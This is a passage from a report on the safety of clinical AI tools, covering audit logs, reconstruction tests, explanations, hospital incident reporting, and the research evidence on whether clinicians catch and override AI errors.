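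Without the fourth entry, an investigator could not determine the cause. The remaining entries show that the AI had its result ready at 14:05 and that the radiologist signed a normal report at 14:07. The investigator would probably conclude that the radiologist saw the mark and dismissed it. Running the AI again would strengthen that suspicion, because it would find the nodule again. The radiologist has read thousands of X-rays since and is unlikely to remember this one. The hospital might then retrain the radiologist without fixing the viewer.

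The other gaps would matter less in this case. If the score were missing, for example, the investigator could run version 3.2 on the archived X-ray. But the investigation depends on how long the hospital keeps its logs. If it deleted them after six months, they would have been gone before anyone knew about the cancer.

### Rebuilding cases from the logs

Before relying on the system, a hospital can test its records by asking an outsider to reconstruct a sample of cases from the logs alone. The result is the share of cases the outsider reconstructs correctly.

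1. The hospital collects the cases. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Emergency Medicine* describes "silent deployment", in which a tool runs on live patient records but staff cannot see its outputs. This produces realistic inputs and outputs. To test the records of what clinicians saw and did, the hospital adds simulated cases, some with planted errors.
2. Someone else prepares an answer key, using screen recordings and notes made at the time.
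3. The outsider receives only the logs and may not question the staff or the developer. For each simulated case, the outsider answers the first five questions, because there is no patient outcome yet. Silent cases test only the first three.
4. The hospital compares the answers with the key. A simulated case counts as rebuilt only if all five answers are correct.

This is a stricter test than counting completed fields. If each of the five answers is correct in 97% of cases and the errors are independent, all five will be correct in only about 86% of cases (0.97⁵).

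Suppose the outsider correctly rebuilds 51 of 60 simulated cases, or 85%. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be between 74% and 92%. Even if all 60 were rebuilt correctly, theure failure rate could still be as high as about 5%, by the rule of three. The reasons for the nine failures may be more useful than the score. If six of them concern what appeared on the screen, the hospital knows which part of the record to repair. The hospital should also count wrong answers separately from answers of "unknown", since a log that misleads an investigator is worse than one with an obvious gap.

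The test has no standard pass mark. A tool that recommends drug doses needs a higher one than a tool that drafts appointment letters. The hospital has to repeat the test after major updates, in case they change what the software records.

Real logs contain errors that such a test could reveal. Among 82,171 records of Scout's use, Yeh and colleagues found 1,403 repeated records and 869 that seemed not to match the expected format. They excluded 1,706 in all, or about 2%. A separate export of Scout's sessions contained 101 fewer users than the main log, mostly from before the system-wide launch. They explain that the two exports came from different stages of the project and served different purposes. An auditor would need to know which export to trust, though neither problem suggests that a patient was harmed.

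### Who can check

A log is weak evidence if only the people it might embarrass hold it. Before Scout's wider launch, Duke's information security office found that Scout's audit logs needed to be independently verifiable. In response, the institute that runs Scout also sent the system's prompts and answers to Duke's central log system for health data. The same institute built Scout and wrote the published evaluation, so outsiders have not yet tested how well these logs work.

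The evaluation of the Parkinson's chatbot separated the roles a little more. The developer and the president of the foundation that commissioned the chatbot co-wrote the evaluation, but only clinicians without ties to either judged the critical events. A hospital could similarly ask an outside clinician to review serious cases.

Someone also has to be responsible for acting on the findings. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) describes an "accountability vacuum" in clinical AI, where nobody has clearly assigned the work of monitoring and correcting a system. In the lung cancer example, the manufacturer, the radiology department and the supplier of the viewer could each say that its own part had worked as designed.

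### What explanations add

A record of what happened in a case is different from an explanation of why the model produced that output from its input. An explanation would not have helped in the lung cancer example, because the model was right.

Suppose instead that the AI had given the nodule a score of 0.20. The log would show that the correct version of the model had analysed the correct X-ray, but not why its answer was wrong. An explanation such as a heat map, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the output, might show that the model had responded mainly to the patient's pacemaker. The developer could then test whether the model misses more nodules in patients with pacemakers.

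Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, proposes a way to use such evidence in the safety documents that the NHS already requires. The Explainability-Enabled Clinical Safety Framework has five checkpoints:

- At hazard identification, the team examines which inputs the model relies on overall, and enters any worrying pattern in the hazard log.
- At validation, it checks explanations of individual cases against clinical reasoning.
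- At clinical evaluation, clinicians test whether they can understand and use the explanations.
- At risk control, the safety case brings this evidence together and links it to the hazards.
- After deployment, the team watches for changes in the explanations, which may be a sign that the model or its data have changed.

Two of the main methods for explaining a model's predictions are SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction, and LIME, which uses a much simpler model to approximate how the original behaves near one case. Gigiu illustrates them with a simulated sepsis warning system. SHAP showed that the model relied heavily on age and white blood cell count, and too little on breathing rate and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood in severe sepsis. The team recorded a new hazard, which was that the model might miss unusual cases. After retraining, the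 model's reliance on the inputs was better balanced.

The example shows how an explanation can help a team find a hazard before any patient is harmed. It is weaker evidence that the team removed the hazard. A model with better-balanced inputs may still miss the same patients, so the safety case would also need a count of missed patients before and after retraining. Gigiu accepts that explanations can support other safety evidence but not replace it.

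The framework is still a proposal, and nobody had tried it in a live NHS setting when Gigiu published it in November 2025. Gigiu suggests a pilot in the AI Airlock, a British programme for testing medical AI, and wants hospitals to start with lower-risk uses such as documentation.

Explanations can also be unreliable. SHAP and LIME may give different results for the same case, depending on how they sample the data. Gigiu therefore recommends measuring how stable the explanations are and storing each one with the version that produced it. A language model can give reasons for its answer, but those reasons are another output and may not describe how it reached the answer. The log should include them, especially if the clinician read them, but an investigator should not assume they show what caused an error.

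Citations are easier to check because Scout links each claim to the note or test result that supports it. In an earlier trial, a manual review of 187 claims found no fabricated content. Checking citations cannot reveal important notes that Scout left out, so a reviewer also has to search the patient's record for them.

### What hospitals do now

Few hospitals seem to have a settled way of tracking harm from AI. *AI Safety in Health Systems*, a Duke University white paper (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), found "no widely adopted organizational practices and procedures" for keeping patients safe when clinicians use AI tools. This finding is informed opinion rather than a survey result, since it is based on a workshop and interviews with hospital leaders, developers and regulators.

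They also explain why ordinary incident reporting misses problems with AI. Patients and families are often the first to notice harm, but they seldom know the hospital used AI. Staff may not know either, or may report an error without mentioning the tool. The woman with lung cancer might complain about a late diagnosis, but her complaint would give no one a reason to check the AI's log.

Joyce and colleagues want each hospital to keep a searchable inventory of its AI tools. Existing inventories commonly list a tool's purpose, supplier, inputs, version, owner, known risks and monitoring arrangements. They also recommend that, where possible, the team overseeing a tool be separate from the team that introduced it.

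Duke has added an AI flag to its ordinary system for reporting safety incidents. When someone uses the flag, a clinical reviewer and a monitor from the AI governance team join the usual investigation. They work with the tool's two designated owners, one clinical and one technical. The reviewer records the severity, cause and remedy, including for errors caught before they did harm. Dashboards then show trends for each tool and location. This design seems sensible because staff don't have to learn a second reporting system. But Joyce and colleagues give no figures on how many incidents the flag has caught or missed, and one of them works for the Duke programme that oversees AI.

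Evidence from other hospitals suggests that monitoring often gets less attention than the launch. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026), a news item, reports on a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Clinicians had helped develop or test nearly all the systems, but none of the studies described a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing the systems after deployment. The headline overstates this finding, since a hospital may have a mechanism that its researchers did not mention. Even so, the 12 studies give no guidance on how to set one up.

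Evans (2026) reviewed 32 frameworks for developing and evaluating decision support systems that learn from data, and found none that suggested involving health professionals in monitoring after launch. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps*, a small British study, applied a readiness checklist to two earlier AI deployments. At launch, the items on data protection and procurement were more complete than those on monitoring and on rules for stopping the system.

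Researchers also seldom record what clinicians do with AI advice. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* covers 50 studies, of which only four reported how often clinicians overrode alerts and eight looked at patients' outcomes. Most of the 50 used old data, so they had no clinician responses to record. Manufacturers have studied the last of the six questions least. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, counted the AI devices that the FDA had authorized for the American market by December 2025 and could link only three to a study of outcomes such as death or readmission.

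### Changing versions and varying answers

If a supplier changes a model on its own computers without telling the hospital, the hospital's log may list the wrong version. If the supplier retires the old version, nobody can run it again.

Changing a tool's underlying model can have a large effect. Shah and colleagues tested seven versions of Hyperscribe on 823 cases. The median quality score stayed at 83% to 84% through changes to prompts and data formats, then jumped to about 95% when the team switched to newer underlying models. A hospital that credited its own prompts for the improvement would have been wrong. Another update could make a tool worse just as suddenly.

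Hospitals can protect themselves partly through contracts. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends settling update policies, version numbers and access for audits before buying a system. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* says the hospital should also keep its own record of which version it is using. The hospital can check that record by running the same set of test cases every week. If the answers change while the version number stays the same, the hospital should ask the supplier why.

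Language models can give different answers to the same question, so a change in one answer does not prove that the version has changed, and an investigator cannot replace a missing output by running the model again. Suppose a model that summarises records leaves out a penicillin allergy in one run out of five, and a doctor who receives one of the faulty summaries prescribes penicillin. If the hospital did not save the summary, an investigator who runs the model again has an 80% chance of getting one that mentions the allergy, and may wrongly conclude that the doctor ignored it. Repeated runs are still useful for estimating how often the error occurs.

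### Privacy, cost and unread logs

A log detailed enough for an audit is also a second copy of many patients' records. Scout's log covered 37,002 patients in 11 months. Duke's security review found that one access group had more than 500 members, too many for the existing method of checking who still needed access.

A hospital can reduce how much data it copies by storing a digital fingerprint of each input, a short code calculated from the file. If anyone changes the file, its fingerprint no longer matches. This works well for X-rays, which hospitals archive anyway, but less well for blood results, because a mismatch shows that someone has changed a result but not what the system originally received. For data that staff often correct, the log needs to contain the actual values.

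Reviewing cases takes clinicians a lot of time. For the Hyperscribe evaluation, 20 clinicians spent 919 hours comparing outputs and writing marking criteria, at about 18 minutes for each set of criteria. If checking one of Scout's answers also took about 18 minutes, reviewing all 80,465 of its tasks would take about 24,000 hours. A 1% sample would take about 240 hours, which a large hospital could manage, but it would probably miss rare errors. If one task in 2,000 contained a dangerous mistake, there would be about 40 such tasks and a 67% chance that the sample would include none of them.

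Hospitals therefore need targeted checks as well as random ones. They could review every case in which a clinician rejected the AI's advice, a patient complained, or an output disagreed with a later diagnosis. AI reviewers are much cheaper than people. Shah and colleagues put the cost of a set of marking criteria at about $29.50 if a clinician writes it and two cents if a language model does. But an AI reviewer may make the same mistakes as the system it checks, so clinicians would have to recheck some of its work.

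Even a complete log is useful only if someone reads it. The University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts because nurses complained, although alert counts had already been rising for weeks. Research offers little guidance on when to act. Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, describe the evidence on monitoring methods as "sparse and heterogeneous". *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* says researchers still have to work out which measurements should trigger action.

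Some triggers don't need further research. In the lung cancer example, a program could have counted each week the X-rays that radiologists opened before the AI's result arrived, and alerted the tool's owner if there were any. The hospital might then have found the fault in the viewer within days, and called the woman back months before her second scan.

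## Overriding the system: do clinicians catch its errors?

An override has to work before the patient is treated, whereas even a complete log can only show afterwards that a doctor followed bad advice. Most advisory systems have an override, since a clinician can always ignore the advice, but this is little evidence of safety unless clinicians reject the advice in the right cases. A safety case therefore needs to show how many bad outputs clinicians reject, and how many good ones.

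### What an override needs

Clinicians need certain conditions to override an AI's errors. They need time to consider an output before it takes effect, and information about the patient that does not come from the AI. They must be competent to make the decision without the AI, have the authority to refuse its output, and not be penalized for disagreeing.

The authority to override a system is the easiest of these to write into a policy. European law requires human oversight of high-risk AI, and *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, tells them to name qualified people to supervise each system. Those people must have the authority and the technical means to change the system or switch it off.

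Penalties for overriding a tool are harder to remove. In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon (2026) gives the example of a specialist who examines a thyroid lump and judges it to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If the specialist accepts the tool's output, the patient may have a needless biopsy. If the specialist overrides it, they have to document the decision and reassure the patient, and they may be liable if the lump turns out to be cancer. Accepting the output is easier, even in a hospital where nobody would criticise an override.

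*Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention* suggests that departments treat disagreements with an AI system as something to learn from rather than as individual errors. It also recommends that training cover how to override the system and whom to call when its output conflicts with a nurse's judgement. The suggestions are sensible, but the study did not test whether they work.

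### Unsafe doses on a simulated ward

The most realistic test of overrides in sepsis care took place in a simulated intensive care unit in London. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, gave 38 intensive care doctors six simulated patients with sepsis each. The simulation used a mannequin as the patient, a working monitor, and a researcher who played the nurse.

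The doctor examined the patient and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour. An AI recommendation then appeared on a screen, and the doctor could revise the doses. Finally, the researchers asked whether the doctor would stop the AI's recommended doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

The researchers wrote all the recommendations instead of using a real AI, and gave each doctor four safe and two unsafe ones. The unsafe ones were extreme overdoses or underdoses, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient who had infected, leaky heart valves and already had high blood pressure.

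Over 228 trials, the doctors stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones. Also counting requests for senior help as catches raises the figure for unsafe recommendations to 92%, which is probably too high. Doctors asked for a senior or second opinion in 40% of trials before seeing any advice, so some of these requests were not prompted by the AI. Counting these requests also means assuming that the senior doctor would have rejected the dose.

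Junior doctors, those with under five years in intensive care, asked for a second opinion far more often than senior ones (70% against 28%). In one of each doctor's two unsafe trials, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, stopped an unsafe dose but then agreed to let it through. The attempts had no effect on the other 36.

An 83% catch rate is encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. The doctors were under no time pressure, and the researchers had told them that the AI had done well on past records but had never been tried on live patients. The unsafe doses were also so extreme that ordinary software with fixed dose limits could have blocked many of them. Doctors are most needed to catch the errors that such limits miss, and the experiment did not include those.

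### Explanations got little attention

The screen also showed four explanations for each recommendation: how much better the AI rated its chosen dose than the alternatives, the dose's predicted effect on the risk of death, the five inputs that mattered most, and the past cases that influenced the recommendation. In theory, a doctor could use these to work out why a recommendation was wrong.

The doctors wore eye-tracking glasses, which worked properly for 19 of them. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, counted how often the doctors looked at each part of the room. On average, they looked at the AI screen 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. They looked at each explanation 94 times in unsafe trials and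 75 times in safe ones. That difference could be due to chance, although with so few doctors the study could have missed a real effect. Festor and colleagues add that doctors did not go back to the chart or monitor more often after unsafe advice.

Afterwards, the doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings of individual explanations were unrelated to how much they had looked at each one. A hospital that surveyed its staff could easily conclude that explanations were protecting patients even if hardly anyone used them to check the advice.

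Explanations may even do harm, depending on who reads them. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 medical students. Misleading explanations made their diagnoses less accurate, and correct ones did not significantly improve them. Qualified clinicians seem harder to mislead. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe describes a study of skin diagnosis in which wrong explanations misled lay people but not primary care clinicians. But the clinicians did best when they saw only the AI's prediction.

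Jia and colleagues listed explanations among the six barriers in their safety case for sepsis treatment. On this evidence, a developer should leave that barrier out of its safety case until a test shows that explanations help the staff who will use the system.

### Doctors who improve on weak advice

A doctor can also accept part of a recommendation and change the rest. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) found in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* that this partial correction can make up for a good deal of bad advice.

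The study used a real model, which looks up the 100 most similar past cases and recommends the treatment that had the lowest death rate among them. On the records of 6,928 patients, its choices looked better overall than those of the original doctors. That advantage disappeared in the complex cases where doctors most want help, such as patients with abnormal results in many organ systems.

The researchers then gave each of 228 US critical care physicians written descriptions of four to six complex cases. For each case, the physician chose among 14 to 16 treatment plans. Five experts had already scored every plan without seeing the AI's advice, and a choice counted as optimal if it had the top score. Each physician got one of three kinds of advice, and made one decision without advice.

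| Advice on screen | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than the recommendation itself. It is less certain that the recommendation helped them, because the difference between their 56.3% and the unaided 47.1% could be due to chance (P=0.077). They did significantly better than physicians who saw options to avoid. The researchers had expected the opposite, since a list of options to avoid leaves more of the thinking to the physician.

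This is probably because a single recommendation is easy to adjust. The treatment plans formed a grid, with fluids on one axis and vasopressors on the other. When the AI's recommendation was poor, physicians who saw it seemed to move to a neighbouring plan more often than unaided physicians did (38.8% against 25.5%), typically keeping the AI's fluid plan and changing the vasopressors. Neighbouring plans were optimal much more often than plans further away. When the recommendation was good, physicians who saw it chose neighbouring plans less often than unaided physicians did. A few wrote that the advice had made them think harder, one because "I felt like someone else was watching over me".

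Some physicians did not correct the AI's advice. The share who chose exactly the plan it recommended rose from 8.0% to 26.8%, and the rise was not clearly smaller when the plan was poor. When the AI advised against a good treatment, the share who chose that treatment fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

The physicians spent a median of 106 seconds on each case. The scores came from expert opinion, so nobody knows how real patients would have fared. A suboptimal choice is also not necessarily dangerous, because the experts rated at least three plans in every case as likely to help. But the results show that simply counting accepted and rejected outputs is too crude. If a physician halves a dangerous dose, a log might record an override even though the new dose is still too high.

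### Errors that look plausible

Clinicians do worse when an error is less obvious or when they have learned to trust the system. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) report the largest experiment on this in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*. They asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to assess ten past intensive care patients and rate their concern about each on a scale up to ten. Depending on the condition, participants had no AI, a predicted chance that the patient would need emergency care, notes pointing out relevant data, or both the prediction and the notes.

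*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports a study that deliberately included cases on which the AI did well, moderately and badly. Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. The study measured how well participants' ratings separated emergencies from other patients, so a fall of 100% means they could no longer tell the two apart. A larger fall means they worried more about the other patients than about the emergencies.

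Some of the cases that the AI got wrong were ones that nurses found easy on their own, so the AI led them to misjudge cases they could have handled without it. The explanatory notes did little to prevent this. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the prediction appeared as a solid red bar and overwhelmed everything else on the screen. Most of the participants were undergraduates, which may partly explain why they did so much worse than the London doctors. The London doctors had also chosen their own doses before they saw the AI's.

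Language models can also mislead qualified doctors, even those trained to use them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

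*When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports a trial in which about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given recommendations with errors planted in three cases scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the whole difference came from those three cases, it would be about 28 points on each. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the misled doctors did worse than they would have alone.

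Experienced clinicians catch more of a system's errors than inexperienced ones, but they still miss many. In the mammography experiment in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists saw ten correct suggestions and then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

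These experiments tested isolated errors, but a system can also deteriorate, and clinicians seem poor at noticing this. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 doctors and final-year medical students listened to 40 heart recordings and classified each one as normal or abnormal. They had been told that the AI advising them was 96% accurate, but its accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally zero.

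Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% to 58%. By the end they were overruling more than half of its wrong answers, but from the second block onwards they did worse with the AI than unaided. Only 12.5% mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly about changes. Participants who classified each recording before seeing the AI's answer lost confidence in those first judgements as the AI got worse, even though their unaided accuracy held steady. They apparently took the AI's disagreement as a sign that they were wrong.

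### A rough estimate of what gets through

The London results can be combined with the retrained AI Clinician's 1.9% rate of hazardous recommendations. If doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones, the outcome for 1,000 recommendations would be:

| | Doctor stops it | Doctor lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 16 | 3 | 19 |
| Safe | 284 | 697 | 981 |
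| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

About three unsafe recommendations in 1,000 would reach the patient. The experiment had so few doctors that the true number could easily be anywhere from two to five. If every request for senior help led to a rejection, the number would be one or two.

Doctors would also stop about 280 safe recommendations, so only one stop in 19 would prevent a hazardous dose. When a doctor rejects safe advice, the patient usually gets the doctor's own choice, which may be just as good, but 2.2% of doctors' decisions in the same past records were hazardous. At that rate, 300 stops would lead to six or seven hazardous doses chosen by doctors, twice as many as the AI's three. Some of those choices were probably justified, and doctors would have made them without the AI anyway. Still, the calculation shows why a high rejection rate is not in itself a sign of safety.

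None of these numbers can be assumed to hold on a real ward. The two rates come from different systems, and many of the AI Clinician's hazardous recommendations were probably harder to spot than the extreme doses in the simulation. A third of the recommendations in the simulation were unsafe, compared with one in 52 for the AI Clinician, and people miss more errors when errors are rare. The researchers also asked doctors whether they would stop each recommendation. On a ward, doctors would have to think to ask this themselves, perhaps after months of good advice.

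AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, warns that people rely too much on automation, particularly when they are busy or short of time. Scientific American reports that nurses in California and New York City have demonstrated against unregulated AI tools, arguing that hospitals are spending money on AI while wards remain dangerously short of staff.

This evidence suggests that more than three unsafe recommendations in 1,000 would get past the doctor. Some would face another safeguard, such as a pump limit or an experienced nurse. A doctor on a ward can also see how the patient responds and correct the dose an hour later. Nobody has measured how far these safeguards make up for the weaker checking.

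### The dispute over the clinician in the loop

The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before anyone acts on them, and regulators have generally assumed that this review makes AI safer. Toro-Tobon and co-authors, writing in *The BMJ*, call this arrangement "clinician in the loop" and consider it a flawed solution. They argue that it moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who are already short of time and attention and often cannot see how the AI reached its answer. If doctors cannot reliably catch the AI's errors, their review mainly determines who gets blamed for them.

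Other critics argue nearly the opposite, that doctors spoil good advice. The best-known evidence is a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that 50 doctors diagnosed written cases, half of them with a language model's help. Doctors with the model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model on its own scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it. The heart sound experiment had a similar result at the start, when the AI was right 90% of the time and the people using it were right 81% of the time.

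The two complaints are compatible, since the same doctor can reject good advice and accept bad advice, but they point to different remedies. If doctors miss dangerous errors, the system needs more safeguards. If they mostly reject good advice, some would conclude that it needs less human review.

Defenders of human review can reply that the doctors in London caught most of the dangerous advice, and that those in the American sepsis study made optimal choices far more often than they would have by following the AI. They can also argue that how doctors and AI work together matters more than whether a doctor is involved. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used the same cases as the 2024 trial but customised the language model. The doctor and the AI each assessed the case, and the AI then set out where they agreed and disagreed.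 Doctors scored 85% when the AI assessed the case first and 82% when the doctor did, compared with 75% without AI. Neither of the scores with AI was clearly different from the AI's score on its own.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes from real consultations, some written by doctors with a chatbot's help and some by doctors without it. A classification program could hardly tell the two sets of notes apart, which suggests that the doctors with the chatbot were not simply copying what it wrote. But the researchers planted no errors, so the trial cannot show whether the doctors would have caught any.

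Clinician review is worth having, as its defenders argue, because without it all 19 hazardous recommendations in the estimate would go ahead instead of three. But it cannot be the final guarantee, as Toro-Tobon's group points out. A safety case should treat the clinician as one barrier among several, with a measured failure rate. It should make the manufacturer and the hospital responsible for detecting a deteriorating model, as Schlicker and colleagues also suggest, because they can compare thousands of cases while each doctor sees only a few.

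The argument that doctors spoil good advice is a weaker reason to remove them than it seems, because it rests on average scores in written cases, where a dangerous mistake lowers the score no more than a trivial one. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, for example, doctors who consulted the AI after assessing the case themselves improved their diagnosis or next steps in 36% of cases and made them worse in 8%. Whether the gains outweigh the losses depends on how serious the mistakes in the 8% were, which the scores don't show.

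### Doctor first, a warning light or a second reader

The most popular remedy is to make doctors decide before they see the AI's advice. This is intuitive, and some evidence supports it. In the skin study that Zewe describes, people deferred more to the AI when they saw its explanation first, and the researchers suggest asking users for their own hypothesis before showing any advice.

Randomised trials have been less encouraging about deciding before seeing the AI's answer. In the heart sound experiment, deciding first made no difference overall. When the AI was wrong every time, participants who had decided first were right in 52% of cases, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. In the trial of the customised language model, the order made no clear difference to total scores, but doctors scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps when the AI answered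 first.

When the doctor decides first, the AI can also become less independent. In a sample of cases from the same trial, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent answer 48% of the time when the doctor went first, but only 3% when the AI did. The doctor's typed answer had apparently influenced the AI. A developer could prevent this by withholding the doctor's answer from the AI until it has finished its own. Deciding first may still be worthwhile because it gives doctors practice and creates an audit record, but a safety case should not assume that it reduces errors.

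The system could also flag its own uncertainty. Roy (2026), in *AI-Instigated Human Oversight*, proposes a design in which the model estimates its uncertainty, checks whether the case fits the context it was built for, and calls in a person if either check fails. This is only a design so far and has not been tested with clinicians. It would help in cases where the model's uncertainty is high. A model that is confidently wrong would raise no flag, and staff might then check its output less carefully than if the system had no flags.

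A second reader at least partly avoids that problem, because the check comes from another source. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested an automatic second reader on 72 doctors with AI training. As in the earlier trial in Pakistan, three of the six recommendations contained serious errors. Half of the doctors also saw an accuracy rating and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on the average judgement of three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

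That is the best direct evidence for any of these remedies, although it comes from one small trial. The doctors with the traffic light had also seen a figure for the AI's general accuracy, which may explain part of the benefit. Other models can probably detect planted errors more easily than real ones, and the light will be green for a wrong answer if all the models have learned the same mistake.

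A human second reader would not share the models' mistakes, but would need time. In the London simulation, doctors wanted a senior or second opinion after 57% of unsafe recommendations and 36% of safe ones. At those rates, 1,000 of the AI Clinician's recommendations would produce about 360 requests. Asking took no effort in the simulation, and doctors on a ward would no doubt ask less often. A hospital could reserve the human second reader for the decisions that could do the most harm, such as a large increase in vasopressor, and use fixed limits and an automatic check for the rest.

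### What to measure before deployment

Morey and colleagues propose two minimum requirements for testing AI in safety-critical settings. Developers should measure how people and AI perform together, and they should include cases on which the AI does well, moderately and badly. The second requirement matters because a tool that slightly improves 95 decisions and ruins five may still raise the average score.

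The test also needs a standard for judging the results. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that oversight succeeds if people and AI together either do better than the AI alone or do no worse than people alone. For a safety case, the comparison with people alone matters more, especially when the AI is wrong, because a team can easily do better than a faulty AI and still do worse than it would have done without AI.

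*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* recommends recording the accuracy of doctors and AI together, the time they take to decide, the doctors' confidence and the effect on their workflow. An override test needs some further measurements:

| What to measure | How to use the result |
|---|---|
| Share of unsafe outputs that staff stop, separately for each hazard | Multiply the share they miss by the model's error rate to estimate how many reach patients |
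| Share of safe outputs that staff stop | Estimate the extra work and the loss of good advice |
| The final decision, scored by experts who do not know what the AI advised | Check whether staff replaced bad advice with something better |
| Time from the output to the override | Compare it with the time before the drug would reach the patient |
| How long staff take to notice that the AI is getting worse | Decide how much automatic monitoring the hospital needs |
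| The same staff's results without AI | Check that the system does not make them worse |

The hospital should report these results separately for junior and senior staff, and run some of the test at night or with interruptions. The test should also include a colleague who argues for the AI, as the London researchers did. Staff confidence is worth recording, but it should not count towards a pass, because confidence can change without a matching change in accuracy.

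Testing whether clinicians catch errors is difficult because it can take many cases. As with stopping drills, clinicians who caught all 30 planted errors could still miss as many as about one in ten in the long run. If errors were as rare as in the AI Clinician, a test with 30 of them would need nearly 1,600 cases. At the London doctors' average of 5.4 minutes per case, that would take about 140 hours of doctors' time. With one error in every three cases, as in London, 90 cases and about eight hours would be enough, but staff who keep finding errors will stay unusually alert.

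A hospital could begin with the eight-hour version, which is the easier test. Staff who fail it would almost certainly miss too many errors on the ward, so the hospital can stop testing and redesign the system. If staff pass, the hospital still has to find out how far the catch rate falls when errors are rare, for example by planting a few errors in simulated cases that staff work through over several months.

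## Systems that act without a clinician's review

Some insulin pumps already set their own doses without a clinician's review. Newer AI systems also act without review when they tell patients that their eyes are healthy, renew their prescriptions or telephone them after surgery. Because no clinician can reject a wrong output before it takes effect, the developers of these systems have to show that something other than case-by-case review limits the harm.

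### Four substitutes for a clinician's override

The simplest substitute for a clinician's review is to limit which cases the system may handle. A developer can exclude pregnant patients, high-risk drugs or untested scanners. The software should enforce these limits itself, because busy staff will sometimes forget them. It can enforce them only if it has the necessary information, so a rule against treating pregnant patients fails when nobody has recorded the pregnancy. Developers can test the limits by submitting cases just outside them and counting how many the system accepts.

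Automatic referral passes a case to a person when the system is uncertain, the data conflict or the decision is unusually risky. *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents* (Bisson, Voelker and colleagues, 2026) proposes setting these triggers in advance, such as one for irreversible treatments, and recording who overrides the system.

How much referral helps depends on how many of the system's errors are among the cases it refers. Suppose a model handles 10,000 cases, gets 200 wrong, and refers the 2,000 it is least sure about. If those include 140 of the errors, 60 remain among the 8,000 cases that nobody reviews. But if the model is as confident when it is wrong as when it is right, the referred cases will include only about 40 errors, and about 160 will remain. A safety case should report the error rate among the cases the system does not refer,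 since overall accuracy is a poor guide to it.

Clinicians can review a sample of the decisions the system made alone. This often comes too late to help the patients in the sample, but it can reveal a fault before other patients are harmed.

Finally, patients can have a right to ask for human review. They can use it only if they know that software made the decision, and they will use it only if they have some reason to doubt the result. Patients who are wrongly told that a scan is clear usually have no such reason, unlike those who are refused a prescription.

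### IDx-DR: an eye test without an eye doctor

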